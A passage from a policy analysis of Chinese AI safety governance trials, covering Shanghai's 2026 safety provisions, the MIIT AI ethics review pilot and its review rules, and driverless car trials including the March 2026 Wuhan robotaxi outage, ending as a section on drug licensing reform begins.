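Safety became more prominent in July 2026. On 24 July the city's Party committee adopted a policy document on making Shanghai a centre of innovation in AI development and governance, which Shanghai Observer's *After the Plenum* (2026) describes as a response to a defining question of the era. Zhao Caijing, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, summarises its safety provisions in *以高水平安全治理建设人工智能发展和治理创新高地* (2026). They include:

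- indicators for testing the safety of large models and AI agents;
- graded supervision in important industries and fields;
- technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response;
- research on aligning algorithms with human values and constraining their behaviour.

According to Zhao, sandbox tests and safety assessments would first identify a model's risks, giving regulators a scientific basis for acting on them. This is closer to a frontier AI safety rule than anything in the 2022 regulation. But a Party document directs officials and does not itself create legal duties for companies. To bind developers, the city would have to put these ideas into a regulation or into the Article 65 measures, which have been pending since 2022.

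On 25 August, the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, called on officials to establish and improve graded supervision and speed up work on evaluation standards, Yicai's *奋力把上海打造成为人工智能发展和治理创新高地！* (2026) reported. The wording suggests the system set out in 2022 was still unfinished.

Shanghai is also a centre for technical work on AI safety, though that work has a different legal status. Zhou Bowen, who heads the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, briefed the city's leaders at the August meeting. A month earlier, researchers at a forum in the city had released several reports on frontier AI safety. Sina Finance's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) lists the forum's themes as monitoring frontier risks, preparing for emergencies in which AI agents escape control, and managing risk internationally.

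Such work can give regulators the methods that a safety rule would need, but it doesn't oblige developers to use them. A Shanghai company could ignore even a good test of whether an AI agent resists being shut down until a law, regulation or contract required it. The city's technical capacity is therefore a reason to think it could run a trial, but not evidence that it has begun one.

### Shanghai and Shenzhen as sources of evidence

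Neither Shenzhen's nor Shanghai's AI regulation creates a control group, a duty to report safety results or a date for evaluating the regulation. Shenzhen requires an annual public report on its industry plan, while Shanghai only encourages developers to submit test results. Article 49 of Shanghai's regulation, as translated in AGORA's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022), requires city departments to organise ways to evaluate how well AI applications work and "explore" their wider social impact. Those evaluations cover AI products and don't measure whether the regulation itself prevents harm.

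Pudong's separate powers could allow a rule to be tested there and its companies compared with those in Xuhui. Companies in the two districts share a city government, a labour market and many of the same subsidies, so they differ in fewer ways than companies in Shenzhen and Chengdu. But if a robot maker in Pudong reported fewer dangerous failures than a chatbot developer in Xuhui, the type of product could explain the difference as well as the rule could. Shanghai would do better to cover both districts and phase the rule in, so that similar developers came under it at different times.

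Reporting a trial's results honestly would require new arrangements. The department that would receive test results under Article 16 also promotes the industry. In Pudong, a working group under the district's Party leader coordinates the drafting of new regulations, and the case study that counts those regulations also attributes good results to them. The June 2021 decision requires the district to evaluate its own administrative measures. For a trial to be credible, a body outside both the district and the industry department would have to evaluate it, with access to individual test results.

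Shanghai's legislature can amend the AI regulation at any time, and Article 65 requires the city government to revise or abolish its rules as the technology changes. But neither the regulation nor the Pudong authorisation sets an end date, so the legislature would have to write one into any trial rule. Otherwise the trial could continue without leading to a national law, as Shanghai's property tax trial did for more than a decade after 2011.

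## The 2026 pilot of AI ethics review

Shenzhen and Shanghai wrote their own AI regulations, but the central government organised the ethics review pilot. In May 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes the AI industry, told selected provinces to spend six months putting ethics review into practice. In an ethics review, a committee or service centre assesses an AI project before and during the work. The pilot is probably the closest China has come to a regional trial of an AI safety rule. However, reviews had been required nationwide since March, so the pilot could show how to carry out the rule but very little about whether the country needed it.

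### Two kinds of AI zone

China has two national series of AI zones with similar names, and only one of them determined where the pilot took place.

The Ministry of Science and Technology began its series of AI pilot zones in Beijing in February 2019. By November 2021 it had named 17 cities and one county, Deqing in Zhejiang province. Vice-Minister Li Meng described the zones' work as technology demonstrations, policy pilots and social experiments, according to Xinhua's *China promotes local AI pilot zones* (2020). Most zones have an industrial speciality, such as robotics in Suzhou or logistics in Zhengzhou. Deqing's tasks included driverless cars, smart farming and promoting ethical norms for AI.

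Like those in Shenzhen's regulation, these social experiments study the effects of AI rather than of rules governing it. Researchers might compare clinics that use an AI diagnostic tool with clinics that don't. To learn about a rule's effects, they would have to vary the rule, for instance by requiring outside review of the tool in some clinics but not others.

Economists have also evaluated the science ministry's zones. The zones started at different times, so researchers can compare changes in a city after it received a zone with changes in other cities over the same years. The studies mostly examine economic or environmental outcomes, such as productivity, patents and carbon emissions, which don't show whether AI systems became safer. Official yearbooks report economic figures for hundreds of cities, but there is no comparable public count of AI failures. Anyone testing a safety rule would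 have to start such a count before the rule took effect.

MIIT's own series, the innovation and application zones, also dates from 2019 and focuses on using AI in industry. By 2022 the ministry had named 11 of these zones in ten provincial-level regions. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the ministry held the ethics pilot in the regions that have such a zone. The choice is practical, because a review committee needs projects to review, but it also favours regions where the pilot is more likely to succeed. A service centre in Hangzhou can recruit from local universities and AI companies, while one in a poor inland province might struggle to find staff.

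### The national measures of March 2026

The pilot cities were applying the "Measures for AI Ethics Review and Services (Trial)" (*人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*), which MIIT, the CAC and eight other central bodies had issued on 20 March 2026. The word "trial" marks the measures as provisional, but they have no end date and took effect nationwide on the day of issue.

The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own work. Article 9 requires them to set up ethics committees in line with the 2023 general rules on science ethics, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*. Those rules require an organisation working on AI to have a committee if its research touches ethically sensitive fields, and a developer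 of frontier models would find it hard to argue that its research does not.

An organisation without a capable committee must commission a service centre to do the review. Local governments and ministries may set up these centres at existing institutions.

A review begins when the person in charge of a project applies to the committee or centre. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended products and expected users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet to consider it, including experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. They have 30 days from accepting the application to approve it, ask for changes or reject it, though they may extend this in complex cases. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. Approved projects normally have a follow-up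 review at least every 12 months, and the committee can suspend or end a project if its risks have changed.

Reviewers consider six subjects: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. Controllability is the most relevant to severe harm. For this subject, reviewers must ask whether the system will withstand extreme conditions and interference, whether users can direct it and intervene in its operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. These are sensible questions for the developer of an AI agent, but none of the six subjects explicitly covers dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

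The draft that MIIT published for comment in August 2025 required applicants to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, according to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The final text refers only to risks from the technology's expected application. A committee may still ask how a criminal could use a model, but an applicant can meet the wording of the rule without addressing this. The omission is serious for frontier models because much of the concern about them is that someone will use them in ways the developer never intended.

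The measures set no penalties of their own. Authorities would have to punish violations under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

### Which projects need a second review

Some projects need a second review by outside experts after the first committee has approved them. An annex to the measures, which Geopolitechs translated, lists three kinds:

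- the development of systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- the development of models, applications and systems able to influence public opinion, mobilise society or guide social consciousness;
- the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks.

Enterprises and institutions under the central government apply to the ministry responsible for them, and everyone else applies to the province. That ministry or province then convenes an expert panel, which has another 30 days to give its opinion. The first committee makes the final decision based on that opinion. These projects should have follow-up reviews at least every six months, and both the committee and the experts must review a project again after a major change in risk.

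The panel examines only whether the first committee's opinion complied with the rules and was reasonable. The measures neither require the panel to test the system nor entitle it to use the system. If a developer's own committee accepted a weak safety test, an alert panel might notice the weakness in the documents, but it would have no test results of its own to compare with the developer's.

### Could the list cover frontier models?

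The third category seems the most likely to cover frontier models. A model that carries out long tasks as an agent, without step-by-step instructions, is highly autonomous in the ordinary sense. If a company developed one to run part of a power grid or choose hospital treatments, the project would clearly belong on the list. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so an agent built to probe computer networks could plausibly count too.

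A general-purpose model is harder to fit into this category, as it is under Shenzhen's risk grades, because the category covers decision systems developed *for* risky settings. The second review might apply to a customer who later connects the model to a power grid but not to the company that built the model. The category also would not easily cover a chatbot that explained how to culture a pathogen, because the chatbot would be giving advice and a person would make the decisions.

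The second category fits many large models better, since a chatbot with millions of users can influence public opinion. An expert panel would then review the model mainly because of its influence on society, though the panel could also raise other dangers.

However, Article 26 may remove many of those models from the second review. It lets developers skip the expert panel if rules such as those on generative AI already require registration, filing or approval for the activity, and if that check covers ethics. In its explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), MIIT's science and technology department presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Public chatbots in China already go through the CAC's filing process. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. If so, the filing would rely partly on the company's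 own review, and the company could then use the filing to avoid an outside one.

The exemption is weakest for models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. The CAC's generative AI rules apply to public services, whereas the ethics measures cover research and development. A powerful model that a laboratory used only to speed up its own research could therefore be outside the filing system and still need an ethics review. No other national AI rule discussed so far clearly covers that stage, so the ethics system is more relevant to frontier safety than one would expect from its six review subjects.

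Article 21 lets MIIT and the science ministry adjust the list as needed, so they could also add general-purpose models above a chosen level of capability or computing power. They would have to narrow Article 26 as well, or the review might still not cover most public models.

Timing is also a difficulty, because the application describes a planned project, but developers often learn what a frontier model can do only after training it. Article 17 partly addresses this by requiring the person in charge to report changes in risk promptly. If tests during training showed that a model could help an untrained person make a weapon, the developer should inform its committee, which could stop the work. Most companies would have appointed the members of that committee themselves.

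### What the pilot asked of the cities

MIIT issued the pilot notice on 9 May 2026. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), provinces had until 20 May to nominate one or two cities each and submit their plans, and the pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November. Ten provinces would nominate 10 to 20 cities in total. The 11 days for planning left little time to record how local organisations reviewed projects before the pilot.

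MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the programme as requiring companies and research institutions to conduct reviews. That duty already existed. The pilot added an organised effort to make it work, with four tasks:

- **Local rules:** provinces refine their review procedures, and cities set up coordination between departments.
- **Institutions:** cities help organisations form committees and establish service centres for those that have none.
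- **Practice:** cities try out reviews on real projects using existing guidelines, and provinces run expert reviews.
- **Risk information:** cities, provinces and the ministry share reports and early warnings.

The notice also called for provincial authorities to carry out at least three expert reviews during the pilot, and for the lessons to help update the list of projects that need one. Its other targets were more than five standards, a database of ethics risk cases and technical tools for reviewers. These targets correspond to problems that officials had already identified. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) lists inadequate technical means, incomplete standards and a shortage of governance tools as companies' main difficulties.

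MIIT was to check progress every month, counting ethics reviews and expert assessments, and help with problems. At the end of the pilot, each city was to submit a summary report for evaluation. Regions that performed well would receive official recognition, publicity at major events, and preference in policy and funding.

Three expert reviews are enough to reveal a badly designed form or a panel that can't meet its deadline, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the first committees are. If those committees wrongly approved one listed project in five, a province's three reviews would uncover no bad approval about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), even if the experts never made a mistake. If ten provinces each held three reviews and pooled the results, the chance that all 30 would find nothing wrong would fall to about one in 800. MIIT could learn from the pooled cases only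 if provinces recorded them in the same way and chose them fairly, since a province free to pick its three cases may pick easy ones.

Six months is also too short to observe much of the follow-up system. If a committee accepted a listed project's application on the first day of the pilot, and the committee and the expert panel each used their full 30 days, approval would come around the end of July. The first follow-up could then wait until the end of January 2027, two months after the pilot had finished. Unless cities brought follow-ups forward, the pilot would end before reviewers could find out whether they were right to approve the project.

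### Results published so far

MIIT has disclosed little about the pilot's progress. Vice-Minister Xin Guobin discussed the ministry's AI plans at a government press conference on 26 August, according to 成都商报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026). 新京报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) reported from the same event that the ministry was organising reviews in "multiple cities", but did not name the cities or give the number of reviews or any early findings. By early December, web searches had found no list of the cities and no closing report, though the searches were incomplete and local media may have covered individual cities. The pilot had ended only days earlier, so the lack of closing reports does not yet suggest that anyone is withholding them.

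Some of the institutions were still being set up midway through the pilot. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported on 20 August that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, MIIT's research arm, was preparing a service centre to review projects and advise companies. The academy planned to speed up that work in the second half of the year. Reviewers elsewhere may have been ready much earlier, but a national centre still being planned in August could contribute little to a trial that ended in November.

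Meanwhile, MIIT was promoting ethics governance abroad. On 17 July, it helped launch an international action plan on AI ethics at a conference in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026). The plan calls on countries to classify risks by type and level and to develop "agile" governance. Its principles are general enough that they don't depend on the Chinese pilot's results. But because MIIT has recommended this kind of governance to other countries, it has one more reason to hope that its pilot looks successful.

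### A comparison without an untreated group

The measures apply throughout China, so there is no Chinese city without them to use as a comparison. Companies inside and outside the pilot cities have the same basic duty to review risky projects. Whether ethics review prevents harm or only adds paperwork, it should have some effect in both places, and comparing them would understate that effect.

The pilot cities received extra help, including training, service centres and closer attention from the ministry. Comparing them with other cities could therefore estimate how much this support adds to the legal duty alone. That question is narrower than whether China should require ethics review, but it is useful because a national rule also has to work in cities without much support.

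Some of the necessary data should exist, because Article 30 requires organisations throughout the country to register their ethics committees and listed projects on a national platform and submit annual reports. Researchers with access could check whether committees formed faster in pilot cities than in similar cities elsewhere, and whether more projects reached an expert panel. They would have to allow for the head start of places with strong AI industries. A rise in listed projects would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the city hosts more risky work or that its developers report their existing work more honestly.

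None of these figures measures harm. Researchers could also track complaints about fairness or privacy, or test for biased decisions, since these problems, unlike catastrophes, are common enough to count.

### Reports from the cities that hope for rewards

Each city writes its own closing report. MIIT, which led the drafting of the measures and runs the pilot, oversees the evaluation. A city that discovered its committees had missed serious risks would be reporting a failure, even though it would have learned more than a city that approved 50 projects without incident and can present itself as a success. Officials in other pilots have similar career reasons to favour good news, and companies in the carbon market have falsified reports.

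Recognition and funding give cities a reason to try a rule that may slow down local companies. MIIT could keep that benefit and reduce the distortion by rewarding cities for complete records, including rejected projects and mistakes, instead of for good outcomes. The summary of the notice gives no criteria for high performance, so MIIT may have already done some of this.

The monthly checks help in one way, since a city would find it harder to invent a consistent series of reviews than a single final account. They can also encourage officials to chase numbers. The measures themselves contain two further safeguards:

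- **Separation of reviews:** a service centre may not carry out both the first review and the expert review of the same project. This ban was absent from the 2025 draft.
- **Reporting channels:** local authorities, ministries and organisations must maintain ways for people to report violations.

The first safeguard leaves a gap. The measures allow service centres to offer consulting as well as reviews, and they don't forbid a centre from reviewing a company's project after advising on it.

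The case database could become the best check on the cities' reports. It would need to contain the original application, the first committee's reasons, any disagreement by the experts and what happened afterwards. A database of only model cases could help train reviewers but would be almost useless for evaluating them. Companies would object to publishing trade secrets, and details of dangerous capabilities should stay confidential, but researchers from outside MIIT and the pilot cities could read the full files under a duty of secrecy and publish the totals.

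### What the pilot can still teach

The pilot's most useful findings will probably be practical. Its records could show how many projects fall into each category on the list, how often Article 26 removes the second review, whether 30 days is enough, and whether small companies use the service centres. Zeng Tieyong, a mathematician interviewed in China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026), says the programme aims to develop governance models that can spread nationwide. For that purpose, evidence that reviewers in an average city could not understand the applications would be more useful than another success story from Shanghai.

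MIIT could still test how well the reviewers work now that the six months are over. It could send one application to panels in several provinces and see whether they reach the same decision. Wide disagreement would mean that approval depends on where a company is registered. The ministry could also write test applications with deliberate flaws, such as a missing plan for shutting a system down, and count how many the panels detect. If they caught 12 out of 20, the true detection rate would probably be between 36% and 81%. Even this imprecise estimate would be direct evidence about the quality of reviews, which the cities' own reports are unlikely to contain.

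The law leaves room to act on the pilot's findings. The ministries can revise the list without rewriting the measures, and Article 34 allows provinces to write detailed rules. A province could use those rules to ask committees reviewing frontier models for evidence from dangerous-capability tests, though requiring the tests might need a firmer legal basis. The standards will be harder to change if companies build their procedures and certification around them, so it would be sensible to publish the first ones as drafts until the 2027 follow-up reviews are complete.

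For frontier AI, the expert reviews matter more than the number of committees. Even one review of a leading developer's model could show whether outside experts got access to it, whether they had the skills to question the developer's tests, and how long the review took. If all the expert reviews concerned medical devices and recommendation algorithms, provinces would have experience running panels but not judging the systems a frontier safety rule is meant for.

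## Driverless car trials in Chinese cities

Chinese cities have tested driverless cars on public roads since March 2018, and these local trials have gone further than those in any other field of AI safety in China. Companies now carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, and the national legislature is considering common rules. The trials show that a city can give an AI system more freedom step by step and withdraw it within a day. They have produced much less public evidence about how safe the cars are, and they rely on features of cars that a downloadable AI model lacks.

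### From a 5.6-kilometre road to a draft national law

The city of Beijing issued China's first rules for road tests in December 2017. Shanghai followed on 1 March 2018 and issued the country's first test plates the same day, for a 5.6-kilometre stretch of road, according to the Shanghai government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025). In 2021 three national ministries set common test rules, which cities then adapted.

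Paid services followed in November 2021, when Beijing let companies charge for rides in robotaxis (self-driving taxis) in a southern suburb, with safety staff on board. In August 2022 Wuhan allowed the technology company Baidu to charge for rides in cars with no staff inside. Wuhan became the largest site of Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, with an operating area of 3,000 square kilometres.

The national Road Traffic Safety Law, in force since 2004, is written for vehicles with human drivers, so cities with special legislative powers wrote their own rules. The Shenzhen People's Congress adopted its *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected* (2022) on 23 June 2022. Five months later, the Shanghai People's Congress used its power to legislate for Pudong to adopt the *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the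 Innovative* (2022). Pudong Science, Technology and Economy Commission's *对浦东新区政协七届三次会议第130号提案的答复* (2024), a reply to local political advisers, calls these provisions China's first legislation specifically for driverless vehicles. Detailed rules took effect in March 2023.

In November 2023 the central government launched a separate national vehicle access pilot, which lets manufacturers seek approval for models they intend to sell. City permits, by contrast, cover test fleets. In June 2024 the ministries chose nine groups of manufacturers and vehicle operators for the pilot. In December 2025 MIIT approved the first two models, both at Level 3, which means the car drives itself in limited conditions but a person must take over when asked. One model was allowed to drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. Robotaxis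 are usually Level 4 and need no human driver within their operating area.

A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law reached the NPC Standing Committee for its first reading on 25 August 2026. According to Legal Daily's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026), the draft would allow a self-driving car on public roads only after it passed a test of compliance with traffic rules and its owner registered it. The legislature opened the draft to public comment for 30 days from 28 August, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定* (2026). Searches up to early December found no second reading. Driverless cars in China therefore still operate mainly under local permission, almost nine years after Beijing's first test rules.

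### How permission widens

A city can relax the rules on who supervises the car separately from those on whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (2021) divides the process into road tests, "demonstration application", "demonstration operation" and commercial operation. During demonstration application, a company carries people or goods on a trial basis, normally without charge, and it may start charging during demonstration operation. The table shows the usual order, with the minimum conditions from the 2021 national rules where they apply.

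| Stage | Who can intervene | What the company must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Safety driver at the wheel | No road record |
| Public road test | Safety driver at the wheel | Track tests, including tests by an outside laboratory, and accident cover of at least 5 million yuan per car |
| Unpaid passenger trial | Safety driver at the wheel | 240 hours or 1,000 km of automated driving on the planned roads, with no traffic violations and no accidents for which the test car was responsible |
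| Nobody at the wheel | Staff in the passenger seat, then remote staff | A record set by the city, and evidence that the car can handle its own failures |
| Paid service | Safety driver or remote staff, depending on the permit | Conditions set by the city |

The national rules set no limit on takeovers, the moments when a safety driver has to intervene. This is defensible because a company could meet such a limit by telling its drivers to intervene less. The rules do require each car to keep data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident or failure. Companies must also report to the authorities every six months, and within 24 hours of a serious accident.

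A company needs a different kind of evidence to remove the safety driver. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's technical plan for this step, *上海市无驾驶（安全）员智能网联汽车测试技术方案* (2023), applies to cars that have already completed tests with a driver. It covers how a car recognises a failure and reaches a "minimal-risk" state, for instance by pulling over. Remote staff then become the main human safeguard. The transport ministry's 2023 guidelines for self-driving taxis require at least one remote safety officer for every three cars.

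Guangzhou also widens permission by location. The carmaker Xpeng received a demonstration permit there in October 2026, which China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes as the last major test before commercial approval. Xpeng may carry paying passengers with a safety driver at the wheel. According to Caixin Weekly's *自动驾驶如何走出“试验田”* (2026), companies at this stage can go on to try fully driverless service, first in the outer part of the city, then in the middle ring and finally in the centre. Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) reports that Shenzhen has also adopted a tiered system of roads.

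The process is slow. Shanghai issued its first test plates in 2018 but did not license paid driverless rides until July 2025. Even then, some cars had safety staff in the passenger seat, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai rolls out commercial robotaxi service* (2025). The Pudong government's *Shanghai to expand autonomous driving areas in Pudong New Area* (2025) reported that the city planned that year to open all of Pudong's roads to tests except in key areas such as the Lujiazui financial district. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, so a seven-year trial of safety rules would be out of date long before it ended.

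### What a mileage record can prove

A crash-free record over 1,000 kilometres rules out only very unsafe cars. If a car causes a crash every 333 kilometres on average, it has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of completing 1,000 kilometres without one. More generally, after any crash-free distance, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than three crashes over that distance. The 1,000-kilometre requirement works as an entry check before a closely supervised trial, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

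American roads have roughly one death per 130 million kilometres driven, so a driverless fleet would need to cover about 390 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. Baidu reports more than 240 million fully driverless kilometres across all its cities, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That distance would be too short even without a single death, and Baidu has changed its software and cars along the way. Regulators therefore have to rely on minor crashes and near misses, which are common enough to count but may not have the same causes as fatal crashes.

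Driverless cars can be compared with human taxi drivers, who use the same streets in the same weather. But like the social experiments in the AI pilot zones, this comparison tests the technology, not the rules. Chinese cities have different rules for driverless cars, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well those rules prevent crashes.

### Who pays after a crash in Shenzhen and Pudong

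Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulation, if a car has a driver and the car's side is at fault, the driver pays compensation. If a fully automated car has no driver at the time, its owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can then seek the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the harm.

Under Pudong's provisions, the company that runs the driverless car in the trial must pay compensation first. It can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software developer, the carmaker or an equipment supplier.

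For a robotaxi, the two rules often make the same company liable, because the company that runs the car usually owns or manages it. The rules differ more for a privately owned car, because Shenzhen's regulation covers ordinary registration and use as well as trials. A private owner there could have to pay an injured pedestrian and then prove that the software was defective. Pudong's rule avoids this problem by covering only companies in the trial.

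Under the draft national law, the manufacturer or importer is responsible if a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated system is active, and must prove any claim that the system was not involved, according to 新京报's *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (2026). Shenzhen's 2022 text instead held the driver responsible, or the owner or manager if there was no driver. The draft rule gives the company that can fix the software a direct reason to do so. The burden of proof also makes sense because the manufacturer has most of the data. It is unclear whether legislators learned this from Shenzhen's experience, since the city has not published figures on how often owners recovered money from manufacturers.

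Outside test programmes, Shenzhen's 2022 regulation required Level 4 cars to have a driver. According to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026), the city passed the regulation's first major revision in May 2026, which has been in force since 1 July, and the main change concerned Level 4 vehicles.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu robotaxis across Wuhan stalled in the road. Phoenix Tech's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an opinion column, reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped, while other media reported more than 100. Many were on ring roads. The police said that passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt, though the column reports several rear-end collisions.

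FintecDaily reports that one passenger reached customer service through the emergency button within seconds, opened the door and walked away. According to the Phoenix column, another couldn't get help through the emergency button or the car's phone, and spent nearly two hours on an elevated road until the police arrived.

The police initially blamed a system fault. According to the column, the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as a precaution, but Baidu has not confirmed this. If the column is right, a safety measure caused much of the danger. Stopping is often sensible when one car has a problem, but a hundred stopped cars can block a ring road and overwhelm the people meant to help. With one remote officer for every three cars, a hundred cars would have about 34 officers, none of whom could steer a car that had lost its connection.

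Mileage records are poor at revealing the risk that cars sharing software and servers will all fail together. The calculations above also miss this risk because they treat crashes as separate events. Baidu's millions of kilometres of driving provided good evidence about how its cars handled ordinary junctions, but weak evidence about a failure of their shared system. Regulators would have learned more from a test that deliberately cut the connection to a whole fleet than from another million routine kilometres. Similarly, a flaw in an AI model that many companies use can affect all of them at once.

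Serious incidents had occurred before the outage. In August 2025 a Baidu robotaxi carrying a passenger drove into a construction pit in Chongqing, and that December a self-driving taxi on trial in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, hit two pedestrians. Online videos made both cases widely known.

### How much the public can see

The day after the outage, Baidu's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended all its robotaxis in Wuhan. On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the findings of an investigation and the resulting corrections. Some cars returned to suburban districts in August, but by 5 September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, FintecDaily reports.

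The national response was hardly more open. Regulators stopped issuing new Level 4 permits in April, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze, and three ministries did not answer its questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The news that permits had resumed, in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), also came from unnamed sources.

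Officials have access to much more information. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's draft revision of the city's test rules, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, assigns a public service platform to collect trial data, monitor the cars and help evaluate them. But the commission leads the trials while also planning the growth of the driverless car industry, as it does for AI.

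Cities do publish some reports. Beijing's testing service released each company's test mileage for 2018. The working group responsible for promoting Shanghai's trials produced the city's report for 2022, the Shanghai government's *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2022 年度）* (2023). The report's section headings are celebratory, with a series of firsts and one about seizing the high ground of commercialisation. The report shows what the city has permitted, but it is not an independent safety evaluation.

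China appears to have no regular public record of crashes and distance driven for each company in each city. Companies such as Baidu publish their own totals, which combine easy and difficult roads in several countries. The US road safety regulator, by contrast, publishes crash reports that name the company. Without similar records in China, an outside researcher can't tell whether Wuhan's cars were less safe than Beijing's or whether there were just more of them.

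### What regulators changed

Soon after the outage, MIIT and two other agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis or trials and told local governments to review their own programmes. Regulators also froze permits, which stopped companies from adding robotaxis, beginning new trials or entering new cities, though other operators' existing services continued. The industry-wide review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed in some cities. Regulators had also stopped approvals for several months from late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. Trials can therefore slow down for reasons other than safety, so a pause is not clear evidence that the cars were dangerous.

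On 4 August, MIIT announced a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must tell buyers about their systems' limits and ensure that the systems are as safe as human drivers, include an override and monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

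The version sent for approval in June also dealt with the suspected cause of the Wuhan outage. According to the Phoenix column, it required a car's onboard system to handle a poor connection or the loss of remote assistance. The outage may have strengthened this national standard, but the local trials were only one of its sources. The drafters finished the June version only 11 weeks after the outage, so they had probably begun well before it. The standard also follows a United Nations regulation and a fatal 2025 crash of a Xiaomi car in assisted driving mode.

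### Does the method work for a downloadable model?

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen wanted to release a frontier model with open weights, and the city tried to regulate it like a robotaxi, allowing small trials first, collecting a safety record and widening access if nothing went wrong. This approach works for cars because the city controls where they go, can count their crashes and can take them off the road.

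A robotaxi stays within a mapped area, so a mistake in outer Guangzhou does not injure anyone in the centre. An AI model with open weights cannot be confined this way, because once the developer publishes the weights, someone in Chengdu or Berlin can run the model as easily as someone in Shenzhen. A model offered only as an online service is easier to confine because the developer can restrict accounts by region, but users can evade the restriction and the model's output can cause harm anywhere.

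Crashes are visible, happen at a known place and usually involve an identifiable car. Some harms from AI models can be counted too, such as complaints about a chatbot or failed tasks by an AI agent. But if someone used a downloaded model to plan a cyberattack, the developer would have no record of the conversation, and investigators might never learn which model was involved. Catastrophes caused by AI are also much rarer than road deaths, and measuring the rate of road deaths already takes hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving.

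A regulator also learns little about deliberate misuse from ordinary users. A robotaxi's test trips resemble its later ones, so a good test record gives some indication of how safely it will drive. But an AI model could answer a million harmless questions during a trial and still help the first person who asked how to make a weapon. Developers would have to test for that danger directly by imitating a determined attacker.

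Driverless cars differ most clearly from AI models in how fully they can be withdrawn. Baidu stopped its entire Wuhan service by the next day, and regulators could keep the cars parked for months. A regulator could likewise order a developer to close an online service or stop distributing a model's weights, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The draft traffic law forbids anyone to alter a car's automated driving function without permission, and inspectors can check a car for such changes, but they can't check every private computer on which someone might have removed a model's safeguards.

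Staged permission is therefore reasonable for an online model if the developer keeps records and the regulator can see them. For open weights, the stages would have to come before publication, while the developer still controls every copy.

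## A drug licensing reform tried under a legislative deadline

China's drug licensing reform had a deadline for national review, unlike the local permissions under which robotaxis run in Chinese cities. In November 2015 the NPC Standing Committee allowed ten provinces and provincial-level cities to depart from the national drug law for three years, after which it was to change the law or restore the old rule. It extended the trial once and changed the law in 2019. The deadline forced a decision, but nobody seems to have published evidence on whether medicines licensed under the trial were as safe as others.

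### Why a licence required a factory

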